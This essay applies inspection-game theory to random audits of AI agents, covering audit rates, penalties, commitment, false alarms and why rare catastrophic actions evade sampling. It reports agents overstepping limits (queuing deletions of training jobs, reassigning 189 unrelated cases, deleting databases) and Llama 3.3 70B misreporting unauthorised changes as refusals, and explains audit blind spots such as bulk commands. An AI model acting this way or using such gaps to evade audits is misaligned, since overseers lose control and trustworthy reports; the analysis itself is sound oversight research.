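# Random audits of AI agents: inspection games, penalties and rare catastrophic actions

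## Checking an AI agent by sampling

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that takes actions as well as producing text. The person or firm that runs it (the operator) may let it send emails, edit files, run code or move money with little supervision. The overseer decides which of those actions to check and what happens when a check finds something wrong. This may be a regulator, a customer, the company that supplies the model, or sometimes the operator itself. An overseer that cannot check everything can check a random sample of actions and penalise any wrongdoing it finds. Tax authorities and ticket inspectors have long worked this way. Game theorists call this situation an inspection game, in which one side chooses whether to inspect and the other chooses whether to break the rules. They have used models of it to work out how often to check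 and how large the penalty must be. It is less settled whether their results apply to AI agents, especially where a single action could do enormous damage.

### What counts as one action

There is no agreed definition of an agent. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed systems, Staufer, Feng and colleagues decline to choose among the existing definitions. They include a system if it works with little human oversight, breaks a broad goal into steps, changes its surroundings rather than only conversing, and handles loosely worded tasks. A simpler definition is enough for auditing. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act. A tool is a function the model can call, for instance to search a marketplace or transfer cryptocurrency. The agent works in a loop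 of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

One pass through that loop usually involves a tool call, which is the natural unit to audit and the one Anthropic's study uses. Many calls only read something. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) separates tools for perception and reasoning from tools that directly modify the world outside the agent, and finds that the share of use going to tools that modify the world grew from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. He infers use from downloads of public tool packages, so the figure is a proxy, but the upward trend is clear enough.

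Counting by tool call can miss problems that appear only across several calls. For example, twenty payments, each just under the limit that requires approval, look fine individually but suspicious as a group. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample of single calls cannot show how they combine into longer sequences. The simplest audit models ignore this problem and classify each action as either a violation, meaning something the agent had no permission to do, or not a violation.

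### Why not check everything

Audits require resources, and *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) lists human auditors' time, computation, and hardware such as cameras. In its model, the defender has fewer inspection resources than targets, and some auditors lack the expertise or authority to inspect some targets. If a human reviewer needs one minute per check, 10,000 checks would take about 21 people a full working day, while 200 would take one person a little over three hours.

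*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes the costs of monitoring for a bank whose agents sign up new clients. Storing a record of every step is expensive. Automated checks need computing power, and one set of classifiers at Anthropic at first added more than 20% to the cost of running the model. When a check raises a flag, someone who knows the field still has to decide whether the agent's decision was defensible or discriminatory. Network security teams faced the same problem earlier and turned to sampling, in some cases logging one data packet in a thousand.

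Human attention also lapses, even when a person nominally approves every step. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission by default before acting, and they approved 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company then had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which it had replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was studying its own product and published the results to justify replacing permission requests, and testers may care less about a test environment than about their own files. These limitations don't easily explain the decline within a session, however, which suggests that a few careful checks can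 be more useful than many made by a tired reviewer.

Random audits are useful even when an automated check covers every action, because that check can miss violations. In the same experiment, a classifier that examined every command blocked 89% of the dangerous ones but let 116 through. A slower, more expensive review might catch the rest, but an overseer has to ration it. If the overseer reviews only the actions that the classifier flags, violations that look ordinary to the classifier never reach a reviewer. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits alongside those triggered by warning signs, so that agents do not learn to behave well only when they predict scrutiny.

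### What an audit can do

From here on, an audit means checking one action to try to establish whether it was a violation. Audits can be used to prevent a harm, deter it, or estimate how often it happens. The same audits may serve all three purposes to some extent, but each purpose has different requirements.

A pre-execution audit can stop an action because it finishes before the action takes effect. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Auditing before execution causes delay, since every action selected for audit has to wait. If the overseer selects actions at random, the audit can also stop only the violations that fall in the sample. At an audit rate of 2%, 98% of violations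 go ahead unchecked on average.

Deterrence can also prevent violations that nobody would have audited, because it depends on what the other party expects. An after-the-fact audit, which finishes once the action has taken effect, can therefore still deter, provided somebody can still be penalized. Tax audits work this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, aims both to detect diverted material in time and to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection". *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) takes that phrase as the starting point for its mathematics. When deterrence fails, though, an after-the-fact audit can only punish or correct, and some harm, such as the leak of a database, can't be undone.

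Estimating how often agents take a given kind of action requires only a representative sample. There need not be a penalty, and nobody needs to know about the audit. Anthropic drew 998,481 tool calls at random from its customers' traffic, had Claude classify them, and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, a category that included actions such as emailing a customer. A sample of that size gives very good estimates for common events, but it would most likely miss an event that occurs once in ten million calls.

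How much an audit reveals also depends on what the auditor does. The auditor can check some actions by re-execution, which means running the same computation again and comparing the result with the one reported. If the computation gives the same answer every time, a mismatch shows that the reported result was wrong. But rerunning a model that rejected a loan applicant would show only what the model tends to do, so the auditor has to judge whether the rejection was acceptable, perhaps from the logs of what the agent did.

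An inspector can raise a false alarm, or examine a violation and fail to recognise it. Avenhaus and Krieger use the statistical terms for these, errors of the first and second kind. In general, reducing the probability of a false alarm towards zero raises the probability of missing a violation towards one. The detection probability, *d*, is the probability that an inspector who examines a violation recognises it. Re-execution can bring *d* close to 1 where it applies. The testers who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands had a *d* of about 0.14.

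### Who is there to deter

The operator is the obvious party to penalize. It has money and a legal identity, so an overseer can fine it, sue it or keep a deposit it has paid. It can also narrow the agent's permissions or pay for a better model. The inspection games that Avenhaus and Krieger describe are likewise between an inspectorate and an operator, possibly a state, that may have an interest in breaking an agreement.

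It is stranger to penalise the AI system itself, which owns nothing that a court could take. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, nevertheless apply to language models the economist Gary Becker's 1968 account of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. In their usage, a model has an incentive to do something if the training signal makes that behaviour more probable, which doesn't imply that the model consciously reasons about rewards. A penalty is then a lower reward during training, and it works by changing the model.

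Once developers have fixed a model's internal parameters, an audit that exposes a violation doesn't change the model unless they train it again. The prospect of a penalty could still affect its behaviour if training has left it with something like goals and it takes possible retraining or shutdown into account when it acts. This may be true of some systems and false of others. A "payoff" for an AI system is therefore an assumption about what its training or goals lead it to pursue, and a calculation that uses one is only as reliable as that assumption.

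Outsiders can also cause violations, for example by planting instructions in a web page that the agent reads. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) addresses such adversaries throughout AI development and use, with models that security planners have used to schedule patrols at Los Angeles International Airport. Other violations are mistakes, such as the cases Stein mentions of agents deleting live databases. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish accidents and quality control from inspection games because an accident involves no strategic adversary. A penalty cannot directly deter a mistake, since nobody chooses to make one, but the penalty may well persuade an operator to spend more on avoiding the next one.

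### What the models assume

If there is somebody to deter, the models assume that this party compares what it gains from a violation with what it expects to lose. The gain, *g*, is what the violator gets if nobody detects the violation. The penalty, *F*, is what it loses when an audit catches it, beyond any gain taken back. Both are measured by their value to the violator, and neither need be related to the harm, *L*, which falls on the overseer or the public. An operator that skips a backup may save a few cents of computing and lose a customer's records. Roughly, deterrence works when the expected penalty outweighs the gain, whatever the harm. Deterrence is therefore harder to plan than detection. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that an inspector who only wants to find violations quickly can work from technical quantities such as detection probabilities, but one who wants to deter them must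 also estimate the other side's gains and losses.

The violator must also know roughly how often the overseer checks, though not which actions it will check. *Audit Games* (2013), whose example is a hospital auditing its employees' access to health records, assumes that the adversary learns the audit strategy, either by watching or because the hospital publishes it. This is partly a precaution, because a security measure should hold up even when everyone knows how it works. The assumption also matters for deterrence, because an audit rate can't deter someone who doesn't know about it. An operator can read the rate in a contract, but we would need experiments to find out whether a language model has any usable idea of its own audit rate.

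What follows uses three terms from game theory. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, counting everything the player cares about. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by being the only one to change. A mixed strategy is a random choice made with fixed odds; Rasmusen (2005), in *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*, calls it a rule for "what dice to throw".

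In his example, a tax authority gains 4 whenever it prevents or catches cheating, and honesty costs a taxpayer 1. An audit costs the authority 2, and the fine for a caught cheat is 5. If the authority always audited, everyone would obey and the audits would waste money, but if it stopped, everyone would cheat. The only equilibrium is mixed: the authority audits with probability one-fifth and taxpayers cheat with probability one-half. A cheat then expects to lose 1, the same as an honest taxpayer, and the authority does equally well whether it audits or not.

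If the authority announces in advance that it will audit a random fifth of all returns, and does so, taxpayers no longer gain anything by cheating. In Rasmusen's solution they obey, and the authority's payoff rises from 2 to 3.6, even though it audits exactly as often as before. The improvement comes from committing to the audit rate, which means continuing to pay for audits that find nothing.

### Ten thousand actions a day

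In this example, an agent performs 10,000 actions a day, and its overseer audits 200 of them at random. The audit rate, *p*, is the probability that a given action is audited, which here is 2%. Every action is equally likely to be chosen, and neither the agent nor its operator can predict which ones will be. The numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy and don't describe any particular company. If Anthropic's estimate of irreversible actions held for this agent, about 80 of the day's actions would be irreversible, and the sample would include one or two of them on average.

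Suppose an agent commits 150 small violations in one day, such as copying customer details into files where they do not belong. On another day it takes 9,999 actions without a violation and one catastrophic action, a single violation that does very large and irreversible harm, such as destroying the only copy of a hospital's patient records. What does a 2% audit rate achieve in each case?

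## How the audit rate and the penalty deter a violation

A 2% audit rate deters a violation only if the penalty is large enough compared with what the violator expects to gain. The simplest inspection game, which covers a single action, shows how large the penalty must be. The operator chooses whether to commit a violation and the overseer chooses whether to audit, each without knowing the other's choice.

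The operator receives the gain *g* and bears the penalty *F*. For the overseer, an audit costs *c*, a violation does harm *L*, and catching a violation brings a benefit *b*, such as harm prevented or money recovered. Both players get zero when an action follows the rules and is not audited. The table below assumes for now that an audit always recognises a violation, so *d* is 1. Each cell gives the operator's payoff first and the overseer's second.

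| | Overseer audits | Overseer does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator complies** | 0, −*c* | 0, 0 |
| **Operator violates** | −*F*, *b* − *c* − *L* | *g*, −*L* |

These payoffs assume that an operator caught by an audit returns its gain and also pays *F*. If it keeps the gain, its payoff is *g* − *F* instead of −*F*.

### When compliance pays

An overseer with an audit rate of *p* and a detection probability of *d* catches a violation with probability *pd*. If the operator loses its gain when caught, its expected payoff from a violation is (1 − *pd*)*g* − *pdF*. Compliance gives it zero, so a violation does not pay as long as

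*pd* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *F*).

An operator that keeps its gain has *g* in hand whatever happens and risks only *F*. Its expected payoff is *g* − *pdF*, and compliance requires

*pd* ≥ *g*/*F*.

With *g* = 1, *F* = 49 and *d* = 1, an audit rate of 1/50, or 2%, is just enough to deter an operator that loses its gain when caught. Out of fifty violations, it would on average gain 49 from the 49 that go uncaught and pay 49 for the other one. If it kept the gain even when caught, it would collect 50 and pay 49, so 2% would fall just short. The overseer would then need a rate of 1/49, which means 205 audits a day instead of 200 for the agent that takes 10,000 actions.

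That difference is trivial, but only because the penalty is so much larger than the gain. With smaller penalties it matters a great deal whether the overseer can take the gain back:

| Penalty, as a multiple of the gain | Lowest *pd* that deters if the operator loses the gain | Lowest *pd* that deters if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | none |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 25% |
| 49 | 2% | 2.04% |

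If the gain *g* exceeds the penalty *F*, an operator that keeps its gain profits from a violation even if the overseer audits everything, so it can treat the penalty as a price. An operator can refund customers it overcharged, but it can't give back what it learned when its agent read a competitor's trade secret.

Because only the product of *p* and *d* matters, an overseer can make up for unreliable audits by doing more of them. Reviewers as poor as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, with a *d* of 0.136, would have to check about 14.7% of actions, or 1,471 a day, to deter violations as well as 200 perfect audits would.

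The harm *L* appears in neither condition, but deterrence can fail if the estimate of the gain is wrong. If the true gain is 2 instead of 1, deterrence requires an audit rate of 2/51, about 3.9%. At a rate of 2%, the operator does better by violating every time.

### Fewer audits and heavier fines

Economists have long argued about how to combine the chance of punishment with its severity. *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law* (Posner, 1985) traces the economic analysis of crime to Beccaria and Bentham, and dates its modern revival to Becker's 1968 article. On Becker's account of offenders, a heavier fine can substitute for a higher chance of detection. Audits use up resources, whereas a fine mostly transfers money, so it seems cheaper to audit rarely and fine heavily.

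Under the deterrence condition, raising *F* from 49 to 499 reduces the necessary audit rate from 2% to 0.2%, or 20 audits a day among 10,000 actions. With *F* at 9,999, one audit a day would be enough. In most cases, the operator's ability to pay would limit *F* to well below that.

The argument also assumes that the overseer keeps auditing at its chosen rate. If deterrence works, the daily audit finds nothing for months, and anyone looking for savings will see it as a possible cut. Whether the overseer keeps auditing depends on its own payoffs, which the argument so far leaves out.

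### What an audit is worth to the overseer

Let *q* be the probability that the operator commits a violation. An audit brings the overseer *b* with probability *q* and costs *c*, so it's worthwhile if *qb* is greater than *c*. If *b* is larger than *c*, the only equilibrium is a mixed one, for the same reason as in Rasmusen's tax example. The operator is willing to randomise only if violating and complying pay it equally well, which happens at an audit rate of *g*/(*g* + *F*). The overseer is willing to randomise only if an audit just pays for itself. This gives a violation rate of

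*q* = *c*/*b*.

Suppose an audit costs 1 and catching a violation is worth 20. The agent then commits a violation in 5% of its actions, or 500 of its 10,000 actions a day. With *g* = 1 and *F* = 49, the overseer audits 200 of those 10,000 actions at a total cost of 200, and catches ten violations on average, worth 200 in total.

Since the audits break even, the overseer's expected loss per action is the violation rate times the harm, *cL*/*b*. A pre-execution audit that stops a violation averts the whole harm, so *b* equals *L* and the expected loss is *c*. In the example, the harm would be 20 per violation and the overseer would lose 10,000 a day. Under these assumptions random auditing saves the overseer nothing, because auditing every action would also cost 10,000 a day and would deter the operator completely.

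The loss grows with *L* if catching the violation doesn't avert the harm. For example, an audit that discovers a leaked database might be worth 20 to the overseer, who can then fix the flaw, while the leak does 2,000 in harm. The violation rate stays at 5%, since *b* is still 20, but the expected loss rises to 100 per action, or a million a day. If *b* is less than *c*, the overseer has no reason to audit and the operator always violates.

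Unreliable audits also raise the violation rate. If an audit recognises a violation with probability *d*, the overseer gains only *db* on average from auditing a violation, and the equilibrium violation rate becomes *c*/(*db*). If reviewers were as unreliable as Anthropic's testers, the rate would rise from 5% to about 37%.

### The paradox of penalties

The violation rate *c*/*b* does not depend on the penalty. Tsebelis (1989) derived this result, the paradox of penalties, in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, using a game between the police and drivers who might speed. In equilibrium, how often drivers speed depends only on the payoffs of the police, and how often the police enforce the limit depends only on the payoffs of the drivers.

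If the legislature raises the fine for speeding, drivers may well slow down at first. The police then find fewer speeders and patrol less, and drivers speed up again until violations return to their old level. In the example above, raising *F* from 49 to 99 reduces the audit rate from 2% to 1% and leaves the violation rate at 5%.

Tsebelis aimed this argument at Becker and others who treat the chance of punishment, like the chance of rain, as unaffected by what people do. The police may patrol less because drivers obey the law. He calls the mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who acted as if he were alone on his island. Rewards for compliance have the same problem, since they too change only the potential violator's payoffs. Tsebelis extends the argument to regulated industries, where he expects larger fines to leave firms' behaviour unchanged in equilibrium.

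He writes that to reduce violations, "the payoffs to be modified are those of the monitoring agency". For an overseer of AI agents, this would mean making audits cheaper or making it more valuable to catch a violation. Halving the cost of an audit would halve the violation rate to 2.5%. A fine that goes to the overseer also increases *b*, so the paradox doesn't apply to it in the same way, but an overseer funded by fines has an incentive to report violations that didn't happen.

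The larger penalty also leaves the overseer no better off in this game. The overseer makes 100 fewer audits a day, which saves 100, but catches five fewer violations, which would have been worth 100. Tsebelis nevertheless expects the heads of an organisation to raise penalties so that they can monitor less. The heads would benefit only if they valued catching violations less than their inspectors do.

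Tsebelis argues that this result does not require perfectly rational players. He thinks the same rates would emerge if each side simply moved towards whatever had recently worked better for it, or if the police planned ahead and the public did not. But Agarwal and colleagues, who derive the same kind of equilibrium for a language model and its auditor, point out that gradual learning does not in general lead to that equilibrium.

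Tsebelis's empirical support is also weak. He cites a 1978 review in which Nagin found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. That result is consistent with the paradox, but it is also possible that penalties do deter crime and the data were too poor to show it. An experiment that changes the penalty and records how both players respond would test the prediction much more directly.

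In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), an exchange about the theory, Bianco objected that the game should be a repeated one. This seems important for auditing, because an overseer that deals with the same operator for years has a reason to keep checking after violations stop, since they will start again if it checks less. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) models a situation of this kind, in which one long-lived inspector plans against a changing population of potential offenders who don't look far ahead.

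Ordeshook wanted more than two players and accused Tsebelis of technical errors, while Tsebelis defended his argument. Adding operators does not by itself remove the paradox. If one overseer faces a thousand operators, each with a different gain from violating, it still wants to audit more when the share that violates exceeds *c*/*b* and less when the share is below it. A larger penalty therefore again leads to fewer audits. Having many operators also makes the mixed strategy more natural to interpret, because 5% of them can be violating without any of them choosing at random.

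The more damaging criticism seems to come from Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992). In *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, they show that even when both sides move at once, the paradox holds only if the policy choices are discrete and the change in payoffs is small enough.

A higher penalty can reduce violations when each extra audit costs the overseer more than the last, which is why it matters whether the overseer's choices are discrete. Costs might rise this way if a reviewer with spare time does the first audits and the overseer has to hire specialists for the rest. Suppose the last audit costs 1 when the audit rate is 2%, but only 0.5 when the rate is 1%. Doubling the penalty to about 99 still brings the audit rate down to 1%. At that rate, one more audit is worthwhile unless violations fall to 0.5/20, or 2.5%, so doubling the penalty halves the violation rate from its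 earlier level of 1/20, or 5%.

Large changes in the penalty can also change how often the operator violates. An operator that keeps a gain of 1 and faces a penalty of 0.5 violates every time. If the penalty rises to 49, the operator moves to the mixed equilibrium and violates 5% of the time.

### Announcing a rate and keeping to it

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also show that the paradox does not hold when the policy-maker moves first. In an inspection game, the overseer moves first by committing to an audit rate before the operator decides what to do. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) credits Maschler (1966) with introducing this arrangement, which game theorists call inspector leadership.

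Suppose the overseer commits to auditing 2% of actions, or very slightly more so that the operator strictly prefers to comply. The operator then complies, as Rasmusen's taxpayers did. The overseer pays only for the audits, which cost *cg*/(*g* + *F*) per action, or 200 a day in the example. Without commitment, it lost 10,000 a day if its audits came in time to prevent the leak, and a million a day if they came too late.

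Raising the penalty *F* from 49 to 99 now lets the overseer announce an audit rate of 1%, which halves its costs and still deters all violations. Within this model, then, Becker's case for heavy fines and rare audits holds if the overseer can commit to its audit rate, and Tsebelis's paradox applies if it can't.

Tsebelis considered whether the order of moves matters. He argues that if the police patrolled more than the equilibrium rate, the public would stop violating and the police would then want to patrol less. That may be true, but it matters only if the police are free to change their patrol rate. The survey *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats leadership as a natural fit for inspection problems because an inspector can announce its strategy and bind itself to it.

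The overseer has to resist the temptation to save money by skipping audits. It could sign a contract that entitles its customers to a fixed rate of audits, with compensation if it falls behind. It could also let a program that nobody can easily switch off choose which actions to audit at random. Publishing a target is weaker, since the operator may reasonably doubt that the overseer will still meet it a year later.

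Commitment also makes a wrong estimate of the gain more serious. At an announced rate of 2%, an operator with a gain of 1 never violates, but an operator with a gain of 2 always does. Announcing 4% would deter both and cost the overseer 400 a day instead of 200. The extra 200 is worth paying if violations do serious harm.

### A few inspections over many periods

All of this assumes the audit rate is the same for every action. An inspector with a fixed number of visits faces a different problem, because the operator may be able to count them. In Dresher's sequential game, which von Stengel generalises, the inspector has fewer inspections than periods. The operator plans at most one violation and can see when an inspection has taken place. If the inspector is present during the violation, it catches the operator and the game ends.

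The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. Give the inspector −1 for a violation that it misses, +1 for one that it catches and 0 if no violation occurs, and give the operator the opposite. The inspector's payoffs then depend on what happens in the first period:

| | Operator complies first | Operator violates first |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects first** | −1 | +1 |
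| **Inspector waits** | 0 | −1 |

If the inspector uses its visit while the operator complies, the operator can safely violate in the second period, so the top-left entry is −1. If the inspector waits and the operator complies, the inspector can still visit in the second period, so the operator has to comply again.

Let *x* be the probability that the inspector inspects in the first period. The inspector's expected payoff is *x* − (1 − *x*), or 2*x* − 1, if the operator violates in that period, and −*x* if the operator waits. These payoffs are equal when *x* is one-third. By the same reasoning, the operator violates in the first period with probability one-third.

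In this equilibrium, a violation succeeds with probability 4/9, the inspector catches one with probability 1/9, and no violation occurs with probability 4/9. The inspector's expected payoff is −1/3. The inspector holds back its visit two-thirds of the time because an unused inspection still deters violations.

Von Stengel gives a formula for any number of periods and inspections. With ten periods and the same payoffs, the inspector's expected payoff is about −0.82 with one inspection, −0.64 with two and −0.20 with five. An inspector with only one inspection should use it in each of the first nine periods with probability 1/11 and in the last with probability 2/11. Equal probabilities would be right only if a caught violator lost nothing beyond the chance to violate.

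His version also allows several violations with different rewards, such as thefts of nuclear material that are most valuable once there is enough for a bomb. The inspector usually doesn't know whether it has already missed a violation. This doesn't affect its best schedule as long as the penalty for each violation is proportional to the reward, because the schedule then depends only on how many periods and inspections remain.

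Commitment also helps here, though it no longer deters every violation. Suppose the inspector loses 0.5 even when it catches a violation, because deterrence has failed. Without commitment, the operator in the two-period game violates in the first period with probability 2/3, and the inspector's expected loss is 2/3. If the inspector commits to the same schedule as before, the operator complies while an inspection remains. The expected loss falls to 1/3, all of it from cases where the inspector uses its inspection in the first period and the operator violates in the second.

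An overseer that audits exactly 200 actions a day would have the same weakness if the agent or its operator could tell when an audit happened. After the 200th audit, they could commit violations without risking another audit until midnight. The overseer can avoid this by selecting each action independently with probability 2%, so that past audits don't help predict the next one, though the workload then varies a little from day to day. The overseer can also try to keep its audits secret. In the model in *Imperfect inspection games over time* (2002), the operator doesn't notice an inspection unless the inspector raises a false alarm.

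### False alarms

False alarms weaken deterrence because they punish operators that comply. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir treat inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. The inspector must decide from the data whether a violation took place, knowing that the operator may have manipulated the data to hide one.

Let α be the probability that an audit of a permitted action raises a false alarm, and suppose that the operator pays *F* whenever this happens. Compliance then has an expected payoff of −*p*α*F* instead of zero. If a caught violator loses its gain, deterrence requires

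*p* ≥ *g*/(*d*(*g* + *F*) − α*F*).

False alarms raise the necessary audit rate only slightly when the test is good. With *g* = 1, *F* = 49, *d* = 1 and a false-alarm probability of 10%, the rate rises from 2% to 2.2%. But if the test detects only 13.6% of violations, the same false-alarm probability raises the rate from 14.7% to 53%, and at a false-alarm probability of 12% no audit rate is high enough. The operator then faces nearly the same risk of punishment whether or not it commits a violation, so the added risk is too small to outweigh the gain.

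False alarms also hurt the overseer if it has to investigate them or compensate the people it accused. Suppose it loses 20 from each false alarm, as much as it gains from a catch, and 5% of audits of permitted actions produce a false alarm. In the example with *c* = 1, *b* = 20 and *d* = 1, the equilibrium violation rate without commitment rises from 5% to about 9.5%, because the overseer now needs a higher chance of catching a violation to justify an audit.

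*Inspector Leadership* (2009), a chapter on commitment, questions the use of zero-sum games because both sides want to avoid false alarms, so their interests can't be completely opposed. If deterrence succeeds and every operator complies, every alarm is false, and an overseer that automatically collects the penalty punishes only innocent operators.

A stricter standard of proof reduces false alarms but requires more audits. Suppose a test detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of permitted actions. With *g* = 1 and *F* = 49, the overseer must audit about 249 of the 10,000 daily actions to deter violations, and it will raise about 25 false alarms. If the overseer requires stronger evidence, so that the test detects 60% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of permitted actions, it must audit about 339 actions but will raise only three or four false alarms. The 90 extra audits a day may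 be worthwhile if a lawyer needs a week to resolve each false alarm.

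## Why sampling restrains many small harms but can miss one catastrophic action

An overseer that audits 2% of an agent's actions will probably catch an agent that commits 150 violations in a day, and will almost certainly miss one that commits a single violation. Each violation escapes with probability 1 − *pd*. If the overseer selects every action independently, all *k* violations escape with probability (1 − *pd*)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one is

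1 − (1 − *pd*)ᵏ.

At an audit rate of 2%, this gives:

| Violations in the day | Perfect audits (*d* = 1) | Poor audits (*d* = 0.136) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 33% | 5% |
| 50 | 64% | 13% |
| 150 | 95% | 34% |

The last column uses the detection probability of the testers in Anthropic's permission experiment.

With perfect audits, the first catch comes after 50 violations on average. If each violation does $10 of harm, the agent has caused about $500 of damage by then, and the overseer can correct it or take away its permissions. About one time in twenty, the first 148 violations all go undetected. Poor audits matter more than this kind of bad luck. With a *d* of 0.136, the first catch comes after about 368 violations on average, when the damage has reached about $3,700.

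The formula is exact when the overseer selects each action independently. An overseer that draws a fixed number of different actions, say exactly 200 out of 10,000, is sampling without replacement. If the sample misses one violation, its 200 audits all fall among the other 9,999 actions, so the next violation is very slightly more likely to be among them. Avenhaus and Krieger use the exact formula for this case. With *n* perfect audits of *M* actions, the chance of catching at least one of *k* violations is

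1 − (1 − *n*/*M*)(1 − *n*/(*M* − 1)) … (1 − *n*/(*M* − *k* + 1)).

For 150 violations among 10,000 actions, the exact calculation gives 95.3% instead of 95.2%, a negligible difference. The difference matters when the overseer audits a large share of a small batch. Suppose an agent makes 20 payments, five of them violations, and the overseer audits ten. The exact chance of catching at least one violation is 98.4%, compared with 96.9% from the simpler formula. If 11 of the payments were violations, the overseer would be certain to catch one, because only ten payments go unaudited.

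For a single violation, both formulas give a chance of detection equal to the share of actions the overseer audits. In one of Avenhaus and Krieger's examples, an inspector who wants a five-in-six chance of finding one broken seal among 100 casks of spent nuclear fuel has to check 84 casks.

### Violations that audits never recognise

Both formulas assume that each audit has an independent chance of recognising a violation. That may be badly wrong if the auditor consistently misses one kind of violation. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine language models through tasks in simulated business software, 2,128 runs in all, and compared the database before and after each run to find damage. One task required the agent to wait for a review board's approval before making a change. In the results he released, agents did damage in 58 runs of this task. The simulator's checks failed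 all 37 runs in which the agent had altered the change's status field, but passed all 21 in which it had left that field alone and altered something else.

So those checks caught 64% of the damage on average, but that figure isn't accurate for either kind. An overseer who put 0.64 into the formula would expect an 85% chance of catching at least one of 150 violations at a 2% audit rate. If all 150 were of the kind the checks can't detect, the true chance would be zero, and more audits of the same type wouldn't raise it.

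An auditor who relies on the agent's own account of its work can miss harm in a similar way. In 12 of 16 runs of this task, Llama 3.3 70B made the unauthorised change but declared that it had refused. An auditor who read only the declaration would have recorded 12 safe refusals. Most of the other models did their damage openly, so this may be specific to one model family, but it's a good reason to audit the state of the system as well as the transcript.

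### What clean audits prove

By the same arithmetic, an overseer learns little from audits that find nothing. If each action is a violation with probability *q* and the audits are perfect, *n* audits all come back clean with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This probability is at least 5% only if *q* is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* for large *n*.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a complication that hasn't occurred in *n* operations may still have a true rate of up to 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for samples of more than 30. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations without a single death. Khurdi had only five cases, so he had to use the exact version. Among the models he had held back for the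 final test, five combinations of model and task produced damage, and none of the five failed on every run. The rule of three would mean that up to 60% of such combinations could always fail, while the exact limit is 45%.

For the agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, 200 clean audits bound the violation rate at about 1.5%, which still allows 150 violations a day. Bounding the rate at one in a million would require about three million clean audits, or 41 years of auditing at 200 a day. Imperfect audits loosen the bound, because it has to be divided by *d*. If reviewers recognise 13.6% of violations, 200 clean audits bound the rate at only 11%.

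A day of clean audits is even weaker evidence about a single catastrophic action. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent took one today. If it did, 200 random audits would still miss it 98% of the time, so finding nothing lowers the estimate only from 1% to 0.98%.

The rule also assumes that the agent will keep behaving as it did during the audits. A new model version, a new kind of task, or an agent that waits for a good opportunity to misbehave breaks that assumption. No agent will stay the same for 41 years, so nobody could collect three million audits of it at that pace.

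Testing before deployment has the same weakness. When one of Khurdi's models was capable of damage on a task, a single test run of that task showed no damage 80% of the time on average. That average covers 13 combinations of model and task, all involving models he had also used while designing the tasks. For the five combinations involving held-back models, the average was 57.5%, but that sample was smaller than the minimum he had set in advance. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model he tested, did damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task. A tester would need about 18 runs of that task to have a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once.

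Khurdi designed his tasks to make damage fairly common, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary office work. Few runs were needed for the same reason. A patient tester can find a failure that happens in 16% of runs, but not one that happens once in a million runs.

### Why a single action escapes

Small violations usually give the overseer many chances to catch an agent, but an agent can sometimes do many small harms at once. In one of Khurdi's runs, a model reassigned 189 customer cases unrelated to its task. If it had made 189 separate tool calls, a 2% audit rate would have had a 98% chance of catching at least one of them. With a single bulk command, the chance would have been 2%. A single catastrophic action likewise gives the overseer only one chance to audit it.

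Scheduling inspections cleverly doesn't help much. Avenhaus and Krieger solve a version of Dresher's single-violation game in which an inspection may miss a violation. The game ends once the operator has acted, whether or not the inspector noticed, because the violation has by then succeeded. If the detection probability *d* is below *g*/(*g* + *F*), even an inspection in every period wouldn't deter the operator. The operator then always violates and is equally likely to do so in any period. The inspector's best reply is to spread its inspections evenly too. The chance of catching the violation is *d* times the share of periods inspected, which is *pd* again.

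Detecting a violation late helps much less with some harms than with others. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish two aims an inspector may have. In what they call playing for time, the loss grows until the violation is detected, so detecting it even a day earlier reduces the loss. In a critical-time game, the inspector succeeds only if it detects the violation before a deadline. For nuclear material, the deadline is the time needed to turn it into weapon parts, which ranges from a week to a year depending on the material.

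The agent that copies customer details into the wrong files leaks more of them the longer it continues, so an audit that finishes on Thursday is better than one that finishes on Friday. Avenhaus and Krieger also show that an operator whose gain grows steadily until detection will comply if the expected time to detection is shorter than the penalty divided by the gain per day. If the operator gains $100 a day and the penalty is $3,000, the overseer has to catch it in less than 30 days on average.

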